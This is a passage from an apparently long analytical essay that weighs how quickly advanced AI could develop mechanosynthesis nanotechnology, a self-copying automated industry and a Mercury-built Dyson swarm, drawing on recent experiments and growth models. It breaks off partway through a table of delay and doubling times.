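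Fairly weak forces hold a protein in shape, and most of a cell's machinery works in water, where random motion brings the parts together. Drexler instead wanted stiff parts that move in fixed paths, like those in an ordinary factory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept to weak materials because a protein can still work after a random change, and that an engineer doesn't need this tolerance. They add that aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as birds can. These arguments are a good reason to expect that something better than a cell is possible, but they don't show that a particular design would work or how long it would take to build.

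Drexler and his co-authors also conceded that technology timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature" and that people can only guess at them. They expected progress to depend on tools. Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, for example, was sound in theory, but no nineteenth-century workshop could make its parts precisely enough.

### Smalley's objections

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he made two objections in *Scientific American*. The "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and the arms needed to control them all would not fit into the space. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom that bonds to an arm may not detach when it should.

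Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers. A tool would hold a single reactive molecule in the right place, and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without controlling every atom separately. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that a machine that works like a ribosome would need water and could make only the kinds of material that living things make. Drexler said his machines would work dry and under mechanical control. The post *grey goo is unlikely*, which is sceptical about tiny self-copying machines, mentions the complaint that Smalley made up an unworkable approach and then argued against it.

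Smalley did not prove that Drexler's machines were impossible, but Drexler could not point to any reaction of the kind they would need. The sticky-fingers problem, that atoms would stick to the tool placing them, turned out to be real, though perhaps solvable. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal describes a simulated tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair is still bonded to the tool when it bonds to the diamond, so the tool works only if pulling it away breaks its own bond to the pair and leaves the pair attached to the diamond.

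In one set of simulations, the best version of this tool failed four times out of five. A later paper, with a more advanced simulation, found that it worked every time. Only an experiment could show which result was right.

A panel of the US National Academies reviewed molecular nanotechnology in 2006 at the request of Congress and sided with neither Drexler nor Smalley. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how often they would make mistakes. It recommended experiments to test the theory.

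### Atoms placed by 2026

In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms, one at a time, across a metal surface. The pattern lasted only near absolute zero because no chemical bonds held the atoms in place.

In the 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began collaborating to build a nanofactory. They hoped to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, assemble complex structures and learn to do this in parallel by 2023, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. According to titotal, almost everyone involved worked on theory. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. The microscope's tip easily lost its shape against something so hard, and each time the team had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. Moriarty switched to silicon, which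 was much easier to work with. None of the published calculations about carbon tools had helped with the tip problem that stopped the diamond experiments.

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since got much further. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) introduced the company's method. A scanning tunneling microscope normally scans a surface with a metal needle whose tip has an arrangement of atoms that nobody knows exactly. CBN instead stands tall molecules on one surface and holds a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as a needle of known shape and can also pass atoms to the chip.

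In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave two reactive spots, then lined up a molecule beneath them. They brought the surfaces together in steps shorter than half the length of the carbon pair, imaging after each one, until the pair had moved across. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They also arranged nine pairs in an X, and added a second pair to one already on the chip to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

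This was a large advance since 2023, when titotal wrote that placing even one pair had proved too hard. It also took a long time. Damian Allis, a chemist at CBN, says in Future Timeline (2026) that he had worked on the theory for more than 22 years. According to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, he joined CBN's predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* lists Freitas and Merkle as co-authors of the main papers, so some of the same people have pursued the idea throughout. The company was small, and a larger effort might have been much faster, so its eighteen years are only an upper limit on the intrinsic difficulty.

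Current experiments are still very far from a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues worked at −269°C, with one molecule at a time. Building two chains of four atoms each, side by side, took four transfers with success rates between 84% and 97%, so the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time. At two atoms per transfer, a gear set with 3,500 atoms would take 1,750 transfers. An even chance of finishing without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 2,500, whereas the rates in these experiments were between one in 6 and one in 37. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax this requirement, and CBN's researchers have already removed one stray silicon atom.

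### Yudkowsky and Soares on experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person. While it waited a week for a laboratory result, it would have the equivalent of about 190 years to think. They believe nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect the testing to take very long.

They do accept that an AI would need tests. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their supplement, they compare the wait for results to the time a shopper spends in the shop, which doesn't get shorter if the shopper travels there faster. P in the formula is the wait for results.

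Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the size of P. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they expect an AI to learn more from existing data and to run more tests in parallel. They add that it might find a quicker test that is just as reliable. One complicated experiment can answer several questions at once if someone can untangle the data, which is easier for a very fast thinker. An AI could also build equipment that runs tests faster. Sometimes it could skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. They give the example of GPS satellites, whose designers allowed for the clocks to run with or without Einstein's correction.

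The Human Genome Project is mixed evidence on whether better methods can make a difficult technology quick to build. Scientists expected the project to take fifteen years and finished it in thirteen, mapping most of the genome in the last two with better methods and equipment. A team that had those methods from the start might have needed only a few years. But people had spent much of the previous decade developing them, and even a project good at removing its own bottlenecks finished only 13% early.

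Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Einstein's theory of gravity, which astronomers tested on starlight during an eclipse in 1919. The theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. This shows how much someone can learn from old data. However, Einstein was looking for an unknown law, while a designer of nanomachines already knows the relevant laws and has to work out what they imply for thousands of atoms.

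### The cost of simulating molecules

titotal thinks the fast forecast goes wrong here. Schrödinger's equation, which governs molecules, is almost a century old, but nobody can solve it exactly for anything large. Every electron repels every other, so a computer can't treat them one at a time. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, an exact description of N electrons takes 10³ᴺ numbers. For 28 electrons, about the number in a single molecule of table salt, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

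Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular is density functional theory, which replaces the individual electrons with a map of how densely they fill each region. In its simplest form, the cost of a calculation grows roughly as N³. A more accurate method, called GW, costs roughly N⁴. Suppose that a computer needs one minute for ten atoms with the first method and 100 minutes with the second. If each atom has about ten electrons that matter, the times grow like this:

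| Atoms | Electrons | Cheaper method (N³) | More accurate method (N⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Calculations for a structure with ten times as many atoms take 1,000 times as much computing power with the faster method and 10,000 times as much with the better one. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for running AI, it would take about ten years to grow 10,000-fold, enough for the better method to handle ten times as many atoms. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person would still have to wait for these calculations, unless it found a faster way to do them.

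Even the more accurate method gets a basic electrical property of diamond, one of the simplest materials, wrong by about 8%. Much smaller errors can matter in mechanosynthesis. When CBN's molecule pulls away from the chip, the carbon pair stays with whichever side has the stronger bond. Cowie and colleagues calculated bond energies of 5.200 electronvolts on the molecule's side and 5.139 on the chip's side, a difference of about 1%. Going by these figures, the carbon would tend to stay on the molecule, but in the laboratory it nearly always moved to the chip.

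A fuller simulation of the whole movement does give the observed result, but the researchers published it together with the experiment, so it was not a blind prediction. In a discussion of titotal's argument, the head of another molecular nanotechnology company wrote that simulations often take weeks and still fail to match laboratory results, and expected that even an AI would need years of laboratory work.

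Laboratory work is also slowed by the need for people to order parts, prepare samples and keep the machines running. Titotal points out that a fully automated laboratory would be a huge project in itself. An AI would have to build it without nanotechnology. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they were possible at all. The 2026 results are a reason to shorten that guess, though they removed only the first of the many obstacles titotal listed.

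### Ways around the calculation

An AI could learn to predict mechanosynthesis without solving Schrödinger's equation exactly. Predicting how a protein folds is also hopeless by brute force, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does it well in most cases. It learned from a large public collection of protein structures that researchers had measured over several decades. But no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis reactions, and a program that learns from approximate calculations will copy their errors.

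Learned approximations sometimes work outside the area they were trained on. The same company head described one that was trained only on crystals but was very good for liquids and gases. AI has also solved so many mathematical problems since 2023 that a much better algorithm now seems more likely than it did when titotal wrote. Nobody has shown that such an algorithm exists for the reactions that matter here, and a learned approximation would still need to be checked against some measurements.

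A designer can also choose structures whose behaviour is easy to predict. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CBN. On bare silicon, the CBN researchers' original molecule left its carbon pair behind only 54% of the time, and in many of the other attempts it pulled a silicon atom off the chip. The researchers wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom next to the carbon pair with a carbon atom, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

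The calculated energies help explain why this prediction succeeded. With germanium, the bond inside the tool was only 0.03 electronvolts stronger than the bond between carbon and silicon, too small a difference to trust the calculation. With carbon, the difference was 0.30 electronvolts. An AI that looked for reactions with wide margins might get most of them right without very accurate simulations. It could also make the moving parts large and stiff, so that calculations needing much less computing power would be good enough for them. This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares in the recent experiments, though it covers one kind of reaction on one surface. A nanofactory would need many others, and some may have no version with a wide margin.

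Another route starts with proteins, because the tools for making them already exist. Laboratories can order a protein with almost any sequence, and ribosomes assemble it. Proteins can also help make other materials, as they do in bone. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using proteins to build smaller and more precise tools, which would then make machines from stronger materials. Researchers are already trying to make artificial ribosomes, according to *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, also from the supplement. Drexler and his co-authors thought in 1991 that the protein route could "surely work" but might not be the fastest.

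titotal doubts that a wobbly protein would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and notes that the problem of tools sticking to each other would remain. Muireall, who commented on titotal's post, adds that machines without stiff parts would end up working much as cells do. Each step would succeed only some of the time, so the system would need ways to repair itself and recycle its failures, and this might be no easier to design. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that he now usually speaks of "covalently bonded" machines instead of diamond-like ones, meaning any that strong chemical bonds hold together. This makes it more likely that some design will work, but less clear how much better than a bacterium it would be.

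### How many experiments an AI would need

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In the comments, titotal gave a more than 95% chance that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to progress very fast, gave about the same figure for a nanofactory, whatever it is made of. They also agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build anything possible in a million years.

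Kokotajlo asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a whole country helping them. He guessed they had about a 50% chance of success and might need only a year or two to build a specialised laboratory. He thought clever ideas would be easy to come by and that either data or computing power would be the limit. titotal expected experiments to be the limit and guessed that the AIs would fail. Both admitted that their numbers were little more than guesses.

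In 2022, another critic of Yudkowsky argued that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human labor, because inventions with little earlier work to build on have taken people decades of trial and error. A reader replied that manufacturers had built about 200,000 aircraft within fifteen years of the Wright brothers' first flight. As with the atomic bomb, such dates set only an upper limit on how long development has to take.

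One commenter on titotal's argument tried to isolate the value of thinking by imagining 10,000 of the best human engineers and scientists, who never die or forget anything and have a billion years to think. They can run almost no experiments, and their computers can do only 10³⁰ operations in total, a rough guess at what it might take to train a very powerful AI. The commenter thought this group had perhaps a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology that works the first time, and that a superintelligence might be more capable still.

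The company head answered that they would certainly fail, because no amount of thought could tell them how many fingers someone was holding up behind their back. The comparison is only partly fair, since known laws determine what happens when two particular molecules meet but not how many fingers someone holds up. It works better for the flaws in a real sample or a stray molecule in the vacuum chamber, which nobody can deduce, so someone has to measure them. With limited computing, the team also could not simulate everything and would have to find short cuts. They would have a billion years to look, but we don't know whether any short cuts exist.

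Any real AI project could run experiments, so the date depends on how many rounds of experiment it would need to run in sequence. Suppose each round consists of designing, making and testing a new tool, and takes a month. Twenty rounds would then take less than two years, which is compatible with Cotra's forecast, but 200 rounds would take almost seventeen years.

A blind test of prediction could settle much of this. A laboratory like CBN's would choose a few hundred reactions with tools and surfaces unlike any in the published experiments. An AI would predict what each reaction would produce, and how often, before anyone ran it. If the AI was nearly always right, even when the calculated margins were narrow, simulation could replace most of the rounds. If it was right only for close relatives of known reactions, the builders would have to measure each new family of reactions before using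 it. One such prediction, for the carbon-tipped tool, has succeeded, but the tool's designers chose an easy case.

The test should also include larger structures. Even an AI that predicted every individual reaction correctly might not foresee how several thousand atoms would behave as a moving machine. The best check would be to have it design something like Drexler's gears, then build them and see whether they turn.

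## An automated industry that builds copies of itself

If a nanofactory could copy itself, someone would need to build only the first one. Mines, power stations and ordinary factories might do something similar if robots did all the work in them. No single machine would copy itself, but together they could make everything the industry needed to grow. Most of the technology already exists, so the main difficulty is quantity, since making a billion machines takes time even for builders who know exactly how to make one.

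In 2026, Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works for the funder Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an automated industry that builds copies of itself could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can control robots well enough to do the physical work too, and he calculates how long the physical steps would still take. He posted the work online in parts under the name djbinder. Denain and Ho name the part about solar power as the public example in their Epoch AI essay.

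### Doubling times

An industry that makes its own equipment can add more each year as it gets bigger. Its doubling time, t_d, is the time it needs to double in size. If the doubling time stays constant, growing from size m to size M takes

t = t_d × log₂(M/m)

where the logarithm counts the doublings. Growing a thousandfold takes about ten of them, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each doubling takes a year, the whole process takes ten years, and if each takes two weeks, it takes less than five months.

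Making the target twice as big adds only one more doubling. A project that needs a million times as much machinery as exists today is 20 doublings away, and one that needs a billion times as much is 30 away. Size therefore adds less delay than it seems to, as long as the doubling time is short. The time this growth takes is part of P in the formula T = C/s + P. AI can shorten it by starting with more equipment or by reducing the doubling time, but not just by thinking faster.

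### What industries need from one another

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates the doubling time from input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The US table shows, for example, how much ore, coal and electricity go into steel. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry uses. Binder points out that the method has a good record. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel America would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

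Such a table can be used to calculate a growth rate. In a simple example, one industry makes everything. For every dollar of goods it produces in a year, it needs 80 cents' worth of machines. It uses up 50 cents' worth of the goods as materials and fuel, and another 10 cents' worth to replace worn-out machines. That leaves 40 cents' worth a year for new machines, half the value of the ones it has. If it reinvests continuously, it grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles every 1.4 years.

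With many industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + rKx

Here x lists the output of each industry. A gives the materials each one needs from the others, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment needed per unit of output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible growth rate, r, and the mix of industries that achieves it. The doubling time is 0.69/r.

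The equation leaves out workers, who limit growth today because a new factory is useless without staff. Binder replaces them by adding two industries to the 398 in the American table, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres for AI. All the others buy from these two instead of hiring people. He assumes a robot's body costs $30,000. A robot that worked around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would recover that cost in six weeks.

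If factories ran for as many hours as they would in a national emergency, the automated economy would double in ten or eleven months. Allowing for poorer ores and the time to construct buildings raises this to about 14 months, while running every plant every hour of the week lowers it again to nine. So with 2017 production methods and no new inventions apart from the AI and its robots, the doubling time is about a year.

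The doubling time doesn't depend much on any one assumption. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, doubling takes just over two years at today's factory hours. If half of all output goes to people instead of growth, Binder finds that doubling takes 20 months. Oil is the one resource he expects to run short, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

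### The first doubling

These figures are for an industry that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and few machine tools, so it would first have to shift production toward capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things. Binder modelled this shift industry by industry, on the condition that no one's living standards fall.

Machinery and metal production can double within months because they are small compared with what fast growth requires, and the rest of the economy can supply them. Energy production takes longer because it is already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of equipment. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

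Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs it. He finds that the energy supply can't double in the first two years with current methods, even if people consume no more than they do now. The AIs in Cotra's forecast would therefore have to build starships or nanofactories with less than twice today's energy supply, unless they found much better ways to expand it.

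Starting small delays growth only modestly. In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of national output into the automated industry every year, and total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. The delay is seven years because the automated industry needs about seven more doublings to make up for a 130-fold cut in investment, and each doubling takes roughly a year.

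### Old steel mills and cheap machines

Industry could also grow faster with methods people already know. A robot economy could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and it could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would be a billion times larger after 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would hardly matter by the time it wore out.

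Some of the most useful methods for an industry that copies itself are old. Binder calculates that the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free. Since then, companies have replaced workers with expensive machinery, which saves wages but leaves more equipment to copy. Once robots make labour cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and simple machines may be better than one with five workers and complicated machines.

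With all these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. This is less certain than the one-year figure, because he could compare only 97 of the 398 industries with their predecessors, and nobody knows how cheap most machines would be to build if they didn't have to last.

### A solar power system that lasts one year

In the last part of the series, Binder considered what better technology could do, focusing on energy because it is the slowest industry to copy. In an economy that ran entirely on today's solar panels, the power sector would need about 1.6 years to generate enough electricity to replace itself.

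The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't double in less than 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week, even if nothing else limits its growth. The multiplier is below 1 because new panels start helping to make more panels before the original ones have produced as much energy as they took to make.

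Binder's solar panel is a plastic film, like the sheets farmers lay over soil, that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so well that a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre and only has to last a year. Batteries that charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting it rust would store power for the night, and aluminium cables would carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

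A square metre of this film takes about 4 megajoules to make and would produce 40 watts on average, so the film alone would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours. The complete system would take about ten days to do the same. Nearly two thirds of the energy needed to build the system goes into cables, pylons and voltage converters, and only about a sixth goes into the panels.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. This hardly matters today, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of production. But in an industry that doubles every two weeks, the average factory is only about three weeks old and has had little time to earn back its own energy. Including the factories and the time it takes to process materials and build everything raises the shortest possible doubling time from one week to about two:

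| Energy counted | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| Making and installing the power system | 7 days | 9 days |
| The same, plus building the factories | 13 days | 16 days |

If it doubled every 16 days, a system that produced one gigawatt, about as much as a large power station, would match humanity's total current energy use in seven and a half months. With a doubling time of one year, this would take 14 years.

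### Why there is a floor

Thermodynamics limits how much further anyone could shorten the payback time. The iron in iron ore is bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. Chemists can calculate this minimum for any material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly improved on that.

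If every process in Binder's design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from ten days to three and a half. A more able builder could also try to use less material, but that has limits too. The layer that absorbs sunlight must be at least a few hundred nanometres thick, a thin cable wastes power as heat, and a battery can store only as much energy as its chemical bonds allow. A superintelligence might find a better design than Binder's, but limits of this kind would still apply.

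Delays also matter more as the payback time gets shorter. Let E be the payback time and L the delay between spending energy on a panel and getting the first power from it. The growth rate r then satisfies

r × E = e^(−rL)

The right-hand side shrinks as r grows because a fast-growing industry doubles several times while it waits. With a delay of ten days, the doubling times are:

| Payback time | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a 10-day delay |
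|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 12.2 days |
| 1 day | 17 hours | 4.0 days |
| 0.1 days | 1.7 hours | 2.0 days |

Making the panels with a hundredth of the energy cuts the doubling time only to a sixth of what it was, because the step that nobody has sped up then limits how fast the industry can double, as in Amdahl's law.

An AI could remove some of the delay by planning better, since much of the time between mining a material and using it is spent on transport and storage. But refining copper takes about a week because too strong a current produces poor-quality metal, and solar panels that robots finish laying at sunset produce no power until morning. Binder finds that even if materials wait up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

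### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made an earlier estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. They divide runaway growth in physical production into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. Better management, better training and a shift of people from office jobs to manual ones might together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once.

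In the second stage, robots replace the workers and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings would take about a year each. American manufacturers own equipment worth about twice what they produce in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and good management by AI might halve it. Their estimate matches Binder's, but the two aren't fully independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method.

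The last stage is nanotechnology, if anyone can develop it. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up long before then, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. If robots improve as fast as the whole economy has, their cost will halve after every three doublings, and the doubling time will halve too.

On these assumptions, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion robots on Earth, which is a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Reaching that number would take 30 years if the doubling time stayed at one year, but only about six if it kept falling. The first three doublings would take about half of those six years,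 when the machines are most like today's.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the shortest doubling time that machines might reach. Besides fruit flies, they consider rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks. They leave out bacteria, which are faster but perhaps too simple to build complicated things. Denain and Ho doubt such comparisons. One reason for doubt is that animals eat food that other living things have already made, so they are more like a factory that receives finished parts than one that starts with rock.

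Plants are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from air, water, dissolved minerals and sunlight. According to the Salk Institute (2021), *Wolffia*, a floating plant the size of a pinhead, can double in as little as a day. Some algae take only a couple of hours. But most of the energy in Binder's design goes to smelting metal and sending power elsewhere, which a floating plant doesn't need to do. He accepts that machines that did all their work on the spot might double in a few days.

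### Robot production as a check

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) tests these models against a more ordinary case, in which people run everything and robots do not yet help to build robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. This trend is a poor guide to future growth because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The robotic arm industry, which is mature, makes 570,000 arms a year, and its output takes about eight years to double.

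Denain and Rivière then suppose that at the end of 2027 humanoids suddenly become able to do most manual work and demand becomes practically unlimited. History suggests that production can respond quickly. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, doubling output about every eight months. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, even with government money.

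Robot makers would first have to wait for new factories, which take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. They would also need more reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nothing else used them. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

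In Binder's model of the first few years, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early growth is roughly consistent with Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures. They expect output to be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, so reaching 5 to 10 million three years later would mean doubling about every seven months. This is faster than the whole economy grows in Binder's model with current methods, but a small industry can take metal, motors and workers from larger ones. Once robots are a large part of the economy, robot production can grow only as fast as everything it depends on. This comparison therefore supports the first few years of the model, but not doubling times of weeks.

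### Chips and other complicated machines

An industry can double every two weeks only if production of everything it needs keeps pace. With the faster methods but no new technology, making energy free would cut the shortest doubling time for the whole economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder expects that mining and smelting could also become much faster, but he concedes that robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains and may be harder to speed up.

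An engineer who works on AI at a Samsung chip factory makes a stronger objection in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. A silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of processing steps, and an early step may cause a fault that appears only hundreds of steps later. Engineers find such faults by making real wafers and testing them. The engineer estimates that even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and had good humanoid robots, the growth of advanced chip capacity would rise from 14% a year to 17 or 18% over the next two or three years.

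The engineer admits that this is a guess, and it is about today's factories and suppliers. djbinder replies that his own figures describe an economy that has already reorganised to grow. Chips are a small part of the equipment in such an economy, so it could make up for slow construction by starting more chip factories earlier.

This reply works if the economy doubles once a year. If a chip factory takes three years to build, the economy will be eight times as large when it opens, so builders must start eight times the capacity needed today. They can afford that if chips are cheap compared with everything else. But suppose the economy doubles every two weeks and AI has cut the construction time to six months. The economy would double 13 times during construction, so builders would have to start about 8,000 times the capacity needed at the time. Unless chip factories became much quicker to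 build or new machines needed far fewer chips, the economy as a whole could not keep doubling every two weeks.

Robots also have to last long enough to earn back their cost. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out (Cotra and Lee). By Binder's figures, earning back the cost takes six weeks, so Lee's robot would never do it unless repairs were cheap. Better software might reduce wear on a robot's joints, but engineers would still have to run the motors for a long time to find out how long they last.

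### Whether it would happen

Parts of the solar design are unproven. Binder assumes perovskite panels with an efficiency of 25%. Panels of this kind have reached 28% in the laboratory, but nobody yet makes them on a large scale. The catalyst in his batteries has to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. The panels also contain caesium, a rare metal, and known reserves would run out after a few doublings of the world's energy supply. Binder thinks a version without it should be possible.

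He used AI models to help design the system and to work out how small each factory could be. Most of these factories are only modestly leaner than today's, but the estimate for trucks assumes that they recover the energy used to make them 19 times as fast as the trucking industry does now. Errors of this kind would probably change the doubling time by weeks rather than years.

A larger gap is that Binder allows for decades of engineering progress before his calculation begins. He estimates how fast the system could multiply once it exists, not how long it would take to develop. An AI would still have to make the panels work outdoors, find a catalyst that lasts and build the first robot factories. If that took five years, it would affect when the industry was built far more than whether each doubling took two weeks or four.

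A physically possible growth rate may also never happen. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Governments might forbid it, or people might prefer to consume what the robots make instead of reinvesting it.

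Binder expects competition to overcome such reluctance. If an industry doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival will have four times the production, and he doubts every government would resist the temptation to start first. This is a good reason to expect someone to try, though it doesn't show that they would reinvest nearly everything.

He also argues that a few jobs that robots can't do would not stop growth for long. If people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. But those workers might not have the right skills or live in the right place. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

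## Dyson spheres

Only about half a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an industry that kept doubling here would eventually need energy from elsewhere. A Dyson sphere would collect nearly all of that light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described one in 1960. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, recounts that Dyson first wrote of a "spherical shell". When critics objected, he explained that he had meant a swarm of separate solar collectors orbiting the star.

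A solid shell would be far harder to build than a swarm of collectors. According to *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025), a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a material about seven times as strong for its weight as graphene, one of the strongest materials known. A thin shell would also tend to buckle. The collectors in a swarm would bear almost no load, so they could be made from sheets of ordinary metal.

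Later designs need much less material than Dyson's. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the mass of Dyson's original swarm at about that of Jupiter. The best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm uses less than a ten-thousandth of that mass.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines how easily a civilisation could send spacecraft to other galaxies. The launches would take a great deal of energy, so the paper proposes a Dyson swarm to supply it. The swarm would be built from Mercury, chosen because it is close to the Sun and about 70% metal.

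Robots would first lay a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels would power mines and electromagnetic launchers, which would throw rock and metal into space for factories to turn into solar collectors. The finished collectors would orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury, so the launchers could throw more. Armstrong and Sandberg make five main assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
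|---|---|
| Solar panels at the start | 1 km² |
| Sunlight that collectors turn into useful power on Mercury | one third |
| Share of that power used for lifting material | one tenth |
| Time to turn material into collectors and put them in orbit | 5 years |
| Share of the planet suitable for collectors | half |

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years. The material is enough to surround the Sun with 3.9 kilograms of collector per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

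Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost, but their plan needs one that runs and expands without people. They assume this is possible because they expect that any task people can do can be automated. They treat AI and self-copying machines as plausible "over the next few millennia", and the plan's 31 years begin only once such machines exist and have reached Mercury.

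Getting to Mercury also takes time. NASA's MESSENGER probe took six and a half years to reach orbit around Mercury, because it saved fuel by flying past several planets on the way. A direct flight takes about three and a half months but needs a much more powerful rocket.

### Three days of power and five years of waiting

Energy hardly limits how fast this swarm grows. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. A collector turns a third of that into useful power, and a tenth of that power goes to the launchers, or about 300 watts per square metre.

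Each square metre of collector requires lifting 7.8 kilograms of material, because half of it is waste. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the total is 71 megajoules. At 300 watts, the collector supplies this energy in 2.7 days.

The first batch of material is assumed to take five years to process. In that time, the original panels lift enough material for new panels with about 670 times their own area, but none of it produces power until the five years are up.

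The formula for panels on Earth, which combines payback time and delay, works here as well. With a payback time of 2.7 days and a delay of five years, the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. It has to double about 55 times to grow from one square kilometre to a complete sphere. Shortening the delay has a dramatic effect:

| Delay | Doubling time | Time until Mercury is gone |
|---|---|---|
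| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
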